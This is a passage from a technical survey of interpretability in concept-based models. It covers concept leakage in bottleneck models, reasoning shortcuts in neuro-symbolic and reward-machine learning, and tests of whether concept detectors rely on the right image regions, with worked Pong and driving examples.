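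## Concept values that carry extra information

Even when a program reads only named features, the values of those features can carry information that their names don't describe. Researchers call this concept leakage. For example, a detector that should report whether a ball is on the screen might output 0.91 on one frame and 0.97 on another, and the difference may depend on something other than the ball.

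Let c_i be the true value of concept i, and let z_i be the value that f predicts from the observation x. Concept i leaks if someone who already knows c_i can learn more about x from z_i. Under this strict definition, every detection error counts as leakage, because the errors also depend on x. The usual measures therefore count only extra information that helps predict the correct output.

### A tree that splits at 0.94

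Suppose a Pong detector outputs a score for "ball present". On every frame with a ball the score is above 0.9, but its exact value is

ball_present = 0.91 + 0.06 × enemy.y / 210,

where enemy.y is the height of the opponent's paddle, counted from the top of a 210-pixel screen. One node of a decision tree reads:

```
if ball_present > 0.94:
    move down
else:
    move up
```

The detector's score for the ball passes 0.94 when enemy.y passes 105, so the node moves the paddle down when the opponent is in the lower half of the screen. This can be a useful rule, since the opponent follows the ball. But the node seems to mean that the paddle moves down when the detector is sure there is a ball, which is false.

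Training can produce such a score with little increase in loss. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is −ln z for a correct "yes" with a score of z, which is 0.03 for 0.97 and 0.09 for 0.91. If concept errors have a small weight, the benefit of passing on the opponent's position can easily outweigh this difference. An accuracy test would not detect the leak, because every score is on the correct side of 0.5.

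An auditor who reads only the tree could notice that 0.94 is an odd threshold for a yes-or-no question, since it lies inside the range of scores a confident detector gives. But an odd threshold doesn't prove leakage. Wen and colleagues' robot trees had thresholds of 0.29 and 0.578, perhaps only because training fitted them to the detector's output. The auditor needs recorded scores to tell the two cases apart. If frames without a ball score below 0.1, the test at 0.94 divides frames that all contain a ball, so it must depend on something other than whether a ball is present.

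Even then, the tree and the scores don't show what the decimals depend on. The auditor could compare them with enemy.y only if somebody had recorded it. A leak in a numerical feature may not produce an odd threshold. If the opponent's position shifted ball.y by up to two pixels, the tree might test for 61 instead of 60, which would look normal.

### Two measures of leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond the best that is possible with the true concepts:

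Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

A policy's accuracy can be the share of frames on which the policy chooses the same action as an expert. Suppose the expert moves up on half of the frames that reach the node above, and the node agrees with the expert 90% of the time. The true value of "ball present" is 1 on all these frames, so a rule that used only this value would always choose the same action and be right 50% of the time. Λ is therefore 0.4. The measure is easy to interpret, but it cannot detect leakage when the true concepts already allow perfect accuracy.

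Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use information theory instead. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct output y, in bits, and the mutual information I(u; y) is the amount by which learning u reduces it. Their leakage score for concept i is

max(0, (I(z_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)).

In the example, H(y) is 1 bit because the expert's two actions are equally common, and I(c_i; y) is 0 because the true concept never varies. A test that is right 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, provides 0.53 bits, so the leakage score is at least 0.53. A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

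The subtraction can hide leakage if z_i has lost as much useful information about its own concept as it has gained about other things. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring what the scores add when the yes-or-no values are already known.

### Why a named unit is not a bottleneck

The label loss requires only that c_i can be recovered from z_i. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that it does not require z_i to exclude other information. In the extreme case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

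They demonstrated this with computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The task was to name the object's shape, but the only concepts were its colour and size. Models that passed yes-or-no concept values to the output got about 30% of the shapes right. An ordinary concept bottleneck with the same concepts got 100%, so the shape must have reached the output inside the concept values. Knowing these values also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the picture's orientation, which was neither a concept nor useful for the task.

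To remedy this, Almudévar and colleagues add a training term that predicts z_i from c_i and penalises the difference. The term pulls every "yes" towards one fixed number and every "no" towards another, so in the Pong example all frames with a ball would get nearly the same score. When the term was given enough weight, the leak in the room pictures disappeared and accuracy fell to 30%. It worked less well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the concept values removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about omitted attributes without the term and 17.6% with it.

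Training f separately from P does not prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that each probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it still reflects what the image looks like. Ye and colleagues also freeze f before training P, which removes an incentive to leak, but information may still leak.

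Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage: too little weight on concept errors, a number format richer than the concept needs, missing concepts, and an output stage too simple for the task. Increasing the weight on concept errors reduced leakage in their experiments but never eliminated it.

A simple output stage is a particular concern for programmatic policies, because a short program is one. An ordinary decision tree needs hundreds of leaves to compare the heights of the ball and the paddle exactly. If f trains together with such a limited P, f can subtract one height from the other and output the difference as ball.y. There is some evidence for this effect in classifiers. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) replaced a linear output stage with one that fits a curve to each concept, and the leakage score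 fell from 0.208 to 0.145.

### Rounding to 0 or 1

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 turns both 0.91 and 0.97 into 1, so a split at 0.94 can no longer distinguish between frames that contain a ball. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the correct output. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts.

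After rounding, a concept can carry extra information only through its errors. If it is wrong at a rate ε, the extra information is at most

−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits per frame,

which is 0.29 bits for an error rate of 5%. Concept accuracy therefore limits leakage in rounded values, although it says little about leakage in unrounded ones. For twenty such concepts the limit adds up to almost 6 bits, so small errors in a long list can still matter.

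Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no concept values can carry more information than intended, even when they are correct. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values. Each concept's value recorded which side of its plane an image fell on. The table shows how often a network could tell odd digits from even ones.

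| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

They conclude that leakage may always be an issue, whatever form the concept values take, but Parisini and colleagues treat models with separate training and yes-or-no values as free of leakage by definition. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. The yes-or-no values in the table contain nothing beyond the true concepts, but a hundred true concepts together contain much more information about the image than their names suggest. Similarly, a tree that tests forty correct yes-or-no features might in effect recognise one particular screen, and a reader couldn't tell this from any single feature's name.

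Rounding also discards the detector's uncertainty, which can reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with yes-or-no values start with much lower accuracy than the models it proposes, and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. This loss of accuracy is sometimes avoidable. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Park uses yes-or-no values but also models which concepts tend to occur together. This method identified 72.4% of birds correctly, compared with 67.5% for a method using ordinary unrounded scores, and Park found no leakage.

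### When true values make the output worse

The intervention test can expose a leak. In the Pong example, setting ball_present to its true value of 1 makes the policy choose "move down" on every frame, and its agreement with the expert falls from 90% to 50%.

Moreau and colleagues ran this test on models that sort news articles into sports, music, food and technology from a short summary and a photograph. A language model proposed 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance", and similarity scores from other models served as the concepts' true values. The researchers trained four kinds of model, then replaced predicted concepts with true ones, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data.

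| Training method | Accuracy before correction | Leakage score | Effect of true values on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and output trained separately | 97.3% | 0.027 | Rises, then falls slightly |
| Joint, with a different concept loss | 98.1% | 0.388 | Almost none |
| Joint, with a path around the concepts that is later removed | 98.3% | 0.377 | Falls |
| Joint, with a penalty on leakage | 97.7% | 0.005 | Rises steadily |

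Moreau and colleagues attribute the fall in the third row to the true values overwriting leaked information that the output depended on. The model in the second row leaked about as much, but correcting it made almost no difference, which they attribute to its poor concept detection. A high leakage score therefore doesn't reliably predict that corrections will do harm.

They also give an example of a leak from early in training, when the values of "athletic performance" clearly separated articles about technology, music and food, although there is no reason for food articles to involve more athletics than the others. These differences nearly disappeared as the penalty took effect and concept detection improved. In a separate comparison, the penalty reduced the leakage score from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%.

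Parisini and colleagues measured a much larger loss in a more controlled test. They trained two models on computer-generated images, with weights of 0.1 and 0.01 on concept errors. Both predicted every concept and output correctly. When given the true concept values, the model with the 0.1 weight did as well as an output stage trained on true concepts, but the other did 67 percentage points worse. The leakage scores distinguished the two models despite their identical ordinary accuracy. The researchers regard a fall in accuracy after corrections as a sure sign of leakage, but they warn that a rise doesn't prove its absence.

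### Whether leakage can be benign

A concept list is incomplete if the observation contains information about the correct output that the true concepts lack. This is common in practice, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then necessary. In one test, models identified bird species using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Another model, which passed 500 unnamed numbers to the output alongside the concepts, was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts almost as well.

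Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let r be the part of the model's representation that an intervention leaves unchanged, such as the 500 unnamed numbers.

- **Sufficiency:** r contains all the information about the output that is in the observation but not in the true concepts. In symbols, I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), where the bar means "for someone who already knows c".
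- **Localisation:** z_i contains what concept i contributes to the output, so that this contribution isn't spread over r. In symbols, I(y; z_i | r, other z) ≈ I(y; c_i | other c).

The "ball present" score could not meet these conditions because it encodes both the concept and the leaked position in a single number, so correcting the score erases the position.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a training term that penalizes the errors the model makes when all its concepts have their true values. When the model with 500 unnamed numbers was trained with this term, correcting its concepts improved its accuracy. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also among the leak-free model's top five, compared with 2.0 for a similar model trained without the term. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model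 is less interpretable.

This overlap shows that the two models rank the concepts similarly, but it doesn't show how much the unnamed numbers contribute in total. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that, with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. Such a model can't explain everything that makes a bird belong to its species, but a reader can work out its prediction from its concept values, which is necessary for auditing a program. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that extra information about the output can be useful if it is well controlled, but that information about one concept inside another is always undesirable.

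Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, later found the two conditions inadequate. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because a correction changes z but not r. Suppose that during training z = 1 always occurs with r = 1, and z = 0 with r = 0. P is never trained on z = 1 with r = 0, so training doesn't determine its output for that pair. If f wrongly predicts z = 0 and a person corrects it to 1, P receives z = 1 with r = 0.

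They then studied what happens when people correct a few concepts and leave the rest, which is how such models are likely to be used. They trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, corrections helped on average once all 50 concepts were right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model's loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding a penalty for each correction that increases the loss reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

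These percentages count even tiny increases in loss. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, and the added penalty reduced it to 0.0004. Espinosa Zarlenga had also already written that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, which makes the theorem less surprising. Still, a person who corrects three concepts can't assume that the output has improved, and Verghese and colleagues note that it may not improve even with a complete list of concepts if related ones stay uncorrected.

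*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch by letting a correction to a concept also update the unnamed numbers, according to how they varied with that concept in training. This makes corrections more consistent, but readers still don't learn what the numbers stand for.

### Evidence from policies

All the experiments in this section so far used classifiers, which give one answer per input. A policy's errors also affect which states it visits next, so these effects may be larger or smaller in policies.

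*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a direct test of leakage in policies. The agents learned concepts and actions jointly in a multi-agent game called Clean Up. The test replaced all their predicted concepts with true values from the game at every time step, over 100 runs for each of five random seeds. Performance fell only slightly, which suggests that there was some leakage but that the agents mostly used the concepts as intended. By Parisini and colleagues' reasoning, this test could still have missed leakage that true values do not disturb.

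Other evidence is less direct. Zabounidis and colleagues, in their work on image classifiers, mention a study that reduced leakage between reinforcement learning agents' concepts and reported higher reward. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrected concepts in Pong, Boxing and two other environments, but did so to compare ways of choosing concepts rather than to measure leakage.

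The Clean Up agents chose their actions with neural networks, so the test doesn't show how often a distilled tree contains splits like the one at 0.94. An auditor can check this fairly easily in a tree. For each threshold on a yes-or-no concept, the auditor can take the frames where the concept is truly present and count how many fall on each side. If many fall on both sides, the auditor can round the concept's values, run the policy again and see whether the reward drops.

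## Detectors that give concepts the wrong meaning

A concept value can be exactly 0 or 1, with no extra information leaked through decimals, and still refer to the wrong thing. This can happen when people write the program first and training then adjusts the detector only to improve the program's results, as in Penkov and Ramamoorthy's method. For example, a Pong rule might move the paddle up if ball.y < paddle.y. On a screen 210 pixels high, suppose the detector reports 210 minus the paddle's height as ball.y, and 210 minus the ball's height as paddle.y. Both names are wrong, but the rule gives the right answer on every frame, because 210 − p < 210 − b exactly when b < p. Reward can't correct this detector, since the paddle already moves as it should.

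Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyse such cases under the name reasoning shortcuts. Let c be the true concept values in a scene and α(c) the values the detector reports. The detector has learned a reasoning shortcut if

P(α(c)) = P(c) for every c that occurs in training,

although α(c) differs from c for at least one c. An ordinary detection error makes some outputs wrong, so a low score can reveal it, but a shortcut leaves every training output correct. It also differs from leakage, in which a value carries too much information. Rounding can remove a leak, but it can't repair a shortcut, because the rounded value is itself wrong.

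### The pedestrian and the red light

The standard example is a car whose only rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The detector outputs two yes-or-no values, and training checks only whether the car stopped when it should have. A detector that labels every pedestrian as a red light passes this check.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the detector. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian in the road for a red light during an emergency, the ambulance doesn't stop.

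To count the possible shortcuts, suppose training includes all four kinds of scene and the detector always gives the same report for scenes of the same kind. The table lists the reports that keep every action correct, first with the rule alone and then with pedestrian labels added.

| True scene | Rule alone | Rule and pedestrian labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian, red light or both | pedestrian or both |
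| Red light only | pedestrian, red light or both | red light |
| Both | pedestrian, red light or both | pedestrian or both |
| Possible detectors | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |

One detector in each column is the intended one, which leaves 26 shortcuts with the rule alone and three with the labels. Those three always recognise pedestrians, but when a pedestrian is present they may report a red light that isn't there, miss a real one, or do both.

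Without the labels, shortcuts can still be ruled out if each detector can respond only to its own concept and training includes scenes with a pedestrian alone and a red light alone. Both detectors must report "no" when the road is empty. When there is only a pedestrian, the red-light detector still reports "no", so the pedestrian detector has to report "yes" or the car won't stop. The same argument applies to the red-light detector when there is only a red light. If pedestrians and red lights always appeared together, either detector could always report "no" while the other worked correctly, which gives two shortcuts.

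Two other remedies fall between these extremes. One is reconstruction, which requires a second network to be able to redraw the scene from the reports. Different scenes then need different reports, so the three "stop" reports can be assigned in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, five of them unintended. The other is to train on several tasks. Adding the ambulance's rule has the same effect as labelling pedestrians, leaving three shortcuts, because in an emergency the right action depends only on whether there is a pedestrian.

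The count grows quickly with the number of concepts. If a stop sign is added as a third reason to stop, seven combinations lead to stopping, and the count rises from 27 to 7⁷ = 823,543. Programmatic policies are especially prone to this problem because they usually have few actions and many possible feature values.

### Experiments with digits and driving

In 2023 Marconato and colleagues also tested how often training finds a shortcut, comparing three ways to train a detector through fixed rules. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each output from the detector's probabilities. The semantic loss penalises a network whose concepts and outputs break the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

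In the first digit task, systems had to add two handwritten digits. Training included every possible pair but labelled only the sum. Between 83% and 100% of the well-trained systems still learned a shortcut, depending on the method, but none did when the detector processed each digit separately. If the same network reads both digits, this is because training pairs every digit d with itself. The network gets that sum right only if 2α(d) = 2d, where α(d) is the value it assigns to d, so α(d) must equal d.

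Processing the digits separately was not enough to prevent misreadings when training included only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. If the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a detector can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right.

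The next table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for the digits in the 16-pair task. Without any remedy, the scores for the sums were between 85 and 99. The entropy term encourages the detector to use all the digits about equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
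| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked well, and the best combination differed between methods. Reconstruction alone did nothing, which makes sense because a detector that consistently swaps digits still keeps them distinct.

Training on two tasks worked better. On a small set of digit pairs, systems that learned only addition scored 0 on the digits, systems that learned only multiplication scored between 38 and 78, and systems that learned both scored at least 98. But a second task doesn't always rule out every wrong reading. A detector that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets the right sum and product for that pair, although the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues presents the sums and products of 4 and 5 and of 3 and 2 as enough to exclude all wrong readings.

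The driving test used real dashcam images, 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts for every scene. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A detector trained only on the labels scored 60.3 on the concepts, so most of the remaining error probably came from hard images and poor labels. Marconato and colleagues note that many labels needed for left turns were wrong. Shortcuts therefore account for perhaps 20 points of the shortfall in the concept score.

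### Checking the rules in advance

Shortcuts depend largely on the rules, so people can look for them before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A wrong mapping that satisfies the rules is quick to verify once found, but proving that none exists means ruling out every alternative, and no known method does this quickly for all large rule sets. Counting the shortcuts is also hard (#P-complete), as is finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them (NP-hard).

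These results concern the worst case, and small rule sets are manageable. Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to search for a second valid mapping. If it finds one, they add a constraint that excludes it and search again. In one of their examples, four outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy these rules. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two mappings, which differ in whether the first and last are exchanged. (Takemura and colleagues give four, which is correct only if two outputs may stand for the same digit.)

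Takemura and colleagues show that a rule set can have shortcuts even if exchanging two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another, so testing only for such exchanges is not enough. For example, in arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, every value can shift by one step without breaking a rule.

### From possible shortcuts to learned ones

Such a count includes the mappings that fit the rules, but doesn't predict which of them training will find. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the mappings that the rules' symmetries permit, those the detector's architecture can produce, and those training selects. In the driving example, the rule permits 26 shortcuts, but detectors that respond only to their own concepts can produce none of them.

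Xu trained systems on arithmetic with handwritten digits, ten times per task, and looked for inputs where the system misread digits but still gave the correct answer. All 94 cases occurred where the answer was a product of zero. Both 0 × 3 and 0 × 8 are 0, so misreading the other digit does not change the answer. No cases occurred at twelve other answers where the rules and the architecture allowed them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, every case involved 7 instead.

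These 94 cases are individual misread inputs, a weaker phenomenon than a detector that consistently confuses two concepts. Xu estimated that independent digit errors at the systems' own error rates would produce 6.2 cases per training run. The observed number was 9.4, so such errors would account for about two thirds of the cases.

Xu also corrects the definition of symmetry used by Takemura and colleagues, which applies one relabelling to all concepts and so requires them to share one set of values. The concepts in one benchmark are colours, shapes, materials and sizes, which have different sets of values. Padding the lists of values to equal length made 90.91% of the pairs of valid mappings look unrelated by any symmetry, and using a separate relabelling for each concept reduced this to 0%. The correction doesn't affect the coNP-completeness result, which concerns only whether a second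 valid mapping exists.

If a shortcut can't be excluded, the system can at least indicate which concepts are uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) averages a detector's output over all the reversible relabellings that leave the program's output unchanged. In the driving example, each of the three "stop" reports then gets a probability of one third whenever the car should stop, so the probability of a pedestrian is two thirds. The program has to use the probabilities of whole reports, because if it treated the two concepts as independent, it would give "neither" a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and might drive on.

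In the overview, Marconato and colleagues also describe training five to ten detectors with a loss term that pushes them towards different solutions. Concepts on which accurate systems disagree are suspect, so a person can label those first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the detectors may have found the same shortcut.

### Neural reward machines

Reinforcement learning can also produce shortcuts, with reward instead of labelled outputs as the training signal. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, study tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent has already done. In one grid world, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. An image of the grid shows where the agent is, but not which of these it has already visited.

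A reward machine keeps track of this. It is a small diagram of states, such as "pickaxe visited, door and lava still to come", with a reward for each state. Ordinary reward machines need a detector that already recognises the items. Umili and colleagues supply the diagram but let the detector learn from the rewards. At each step t, their system works as follows:

1. The detector turns the image into a probability p_i for each symbol i: pickaxe, lava, door, gem or empty cell.
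2. The machine updates the probabilities of its states, q_t = Σ_i p_i · q_{t−1} M_i, where the matrix M_i describes how symbol i moves the machine between states.
3. The new state probabilities give a predicted reward. Training adjusts the detector to bring this prediction closer to the reward the agent received.

The policy, here a neural network, then uses both the machine's state and the image. Umili and colleagues found that this approach outperformed deep reinforcement learning methods that can't use the diagram.

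However, the rewards don't determine what each symbol means. The detector can assign the three names to the three items the agent must visit in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways without changing any reward. The gem and the empty cell don't affect the task, so the detector can report each as "gem" or "empty cell", which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. In total, 6 × 4 = 24 mappings are consistent with the rewards, and 23 of them are unintended, even if the agent has seen every possible sequence of cells.

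Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts unremovable because more observations can't exclude them. Their algorithm finds these shortcuts about a thousand times faster than the methods they compared it with. According to the 2026 overview, it found an extremely large number of them for the task descriptions common in this field.

These shortcuts do no harm in the original task, because the detector still distinguishes the items that matter, but they can cause failures in a new task. If the detector has swapped "door" and "lava", an agent told to reach the door and avoid the lava will head for the lava. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to train a detector for an agent that must follow many different instructions. By the same reasoning as in the digit experiments, a variety of tasks should rule out more of the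 wrong mappings, provided the tasks treat the items differently.

### How GRAIL learns relations

GRAIL, the system by Shindo and colleagues that learns relations such as "left of", has an easier perception problem because OCAtari supplies the objects' positions. Each relation is a small network that takes only the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, divided by the screen's width and height, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. The language model's generic definition is a Python function with the same inputs and output. Training penalises differences between the network and this function on a grid of 49 by 49 positions, and the weight of this penalty can shrink to zero by the end.

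The table shows average scores in simplified games without enemies, using only logical rules to choose actions. The language model is Claude.

| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by the language model and left unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned from reward and the model's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |

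In Kangaroo, both the generic definitions and reward were needed. In Seaquest, relations learned from reward alone scored almost as well as the experts' relations, so the score is weak evidence of whether those relations mean what their names suggest.

Shindo and colleagues warn that nothing in reward-based training prevents "left" and "right" from being swapped. This seems too strong for rules like their example, which moves the player right if the player is left of a ladder. Swapping the two relations would send the player away from the ladder and reduce reward. Mistakes that reduce reward only slightly or not at all are more likely to persist.

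To find such mistakes, the researchers drew heatmaps that show a relation's truth value for every position of the player around a ladder or flag. Some looked right. In Skiing, "left of flag" was true mainly above and to the left of the flag, where a skier coming downhill has to decide how to steer. In Kangaroo, however, some versions of "left of ladder" also responded to a ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" was sometimes biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earns the most reward. These errors typically appeared when the penalty had too little weight.

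Measuring the penalty can't replace this inspection, because agents in Kangaroo reached more goals as their relations moved away from the generic definitions. Heatmaps are practical here because each relation has only two inputs, so a single heatmap covers every case, but there is no comparable picture for a detector that reads thousands of pixels.

Shindo and colleagues then froze the relations, restored the enemies and added a neural policy. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's definitions had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the experts' relations. In Seaquest, the system with the experts' relations scored highest but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions did so 1.05 times per game. The neural policy also affects these results, so they don't test the meaning of the relations in isolation.

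### When the program is learned too

So far the program has been fixed. If training can also change the program, from P to P′, the condition for a shortcut becomes

P′(α(c)) = P(c) for every c that occurs in training.

This is easier to satisfy because the program can adapt to the detector's mistakes. In the driving example, the detector can now use any of the four reports for an empty road, as long as it doesn't use that report for any scene where the car should stop. This allows 4 × 27 = 108 mappings instead of 27.

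Some wrong mappings from scenes to concepts are harmless. If the detector reports "pedestrian" exactly when there is none, and the learned rule tests for the opposite, a person with a few labelled images can correct the name and the rule together. Other mappings assign the same concept to different scenes, and renaming the concept can't separate those scenes again.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues call these cases joint reasoning shortcuts and illustrate them with a system that must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. Training includes every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A detector can report 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, and the program can learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer, 0 or 1, for every training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

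Many of the remedies described above don't work for joint shortcuts. Concept labels can make the detector accurate, but the program may still learn a wrong rule for combinations of concepts that weren't in the training data. Testing the program on those combinations can expose the error, and this is easier with a short program than with a network.

Joint shortcuts are another reason to freeze a detector before learning the program. The overview also describes a later extension of neural reward machines that learns both the diagram and the symbols from the agent's experience. It looks for shortcuts to merge redundant symbols and states. This makes the diagram much smaller and easier to follow, but a person still has to work out what the remaining symbols mean.

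## Which parts of the image a concept detector uses

A learned detector may compute an accurate ball.y partly from the opponent's paddle. Removing the opponent from the program's inputs fixed the SCoBots agents in Pong, but with such a detector the program would still receive information about the paddle's position through ball.y.

Locality is the property that rules this out. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define the local region L_j(x) of concept j as a smallest set of pixels in image x that fully determines the concept's value. A detector f respects locality if

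f_j(x′) = f_j(x) whenever x and x′ agree on every pixel in L_j(x).

For "white tail", the relevant region is the tail. When a concept is absent, the region can be very large, since a detector must check the whole screen to establish that there is no ball. Tests of locality therefore tend to use images that contain the concept.

### Three meanings of attention

When researchers write that a network "attends to" part of an image, they may be referring to the weights in an attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from many image locations. A large weight on the tail's location doesn't prove that the output depends on the tail, because earlier layers may already have mixed information between locations. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, make the same point about networks that produce a map of evidence for each concept.

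A saliency map is another way to show which parts of the image a detector uses. It estimates how much each pixel matters. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the concept value changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Suppose a detector computes "white tail" as min(1, h + t), where h and t are the amounts of white on the head and the tail. If both are 1, a slight change to either leaves the output at 1. The gradient is then zero everywhere, although the output depends entirely on the head and the tail.

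The third meaning is the effect of changing part of the image, measured by covering or repainting the tail, for example, then running the detector again and comparing the outputs. An auditor needs this kind of evidence to find out what would happen in a different situation, such as whether ball.y would change if only the opponent moved. Attention weights and saliency maps can suggest which changes to try.

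Covering one region at a time can also miss parts of the image that the detector uses. In the example above, covering only the tail or only the head has no effect, but covering both lowers the output to 0. Keeping one region and covering everything else would show that either part is enough. *SL-CBM* (2026) builds on the similar idea that an image masked with a concept's saliency map should still show the concept, which it calls locality faithfulness.

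### Saliency maps of birds

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* presents saliency maps for the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, all from images on which the models predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, whether the detector was trained jointly with the output or independently. For "leg colour", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. The researchers suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks.

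In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It distributes the output's value backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. Their detectors got 95% to 97% of the concepts right, but the relevance again spread over the whole bird, and the eyes stood out most often.

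They also measured the distance from each map's peak to the part that the concept names. It averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, and two random points on the bird would be closer. The peaks may therefore locate the part little better than a random point on the bird would.

The reliability of a saliency map depends on the method used to compute it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had random weights. Adebayo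 and colleagues attribute this to the method multiplying gradients by the input, which leaves the image's own structure visible in the map.

The "wing pattern" maps used integrated gradients, so they might have shown a whole bird even for an untrained network. The "leg colour" result is harder to dismiss because plain gradients also missed the leg. But a map can pass the test without being accurate, since passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights.

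### Labels for each image

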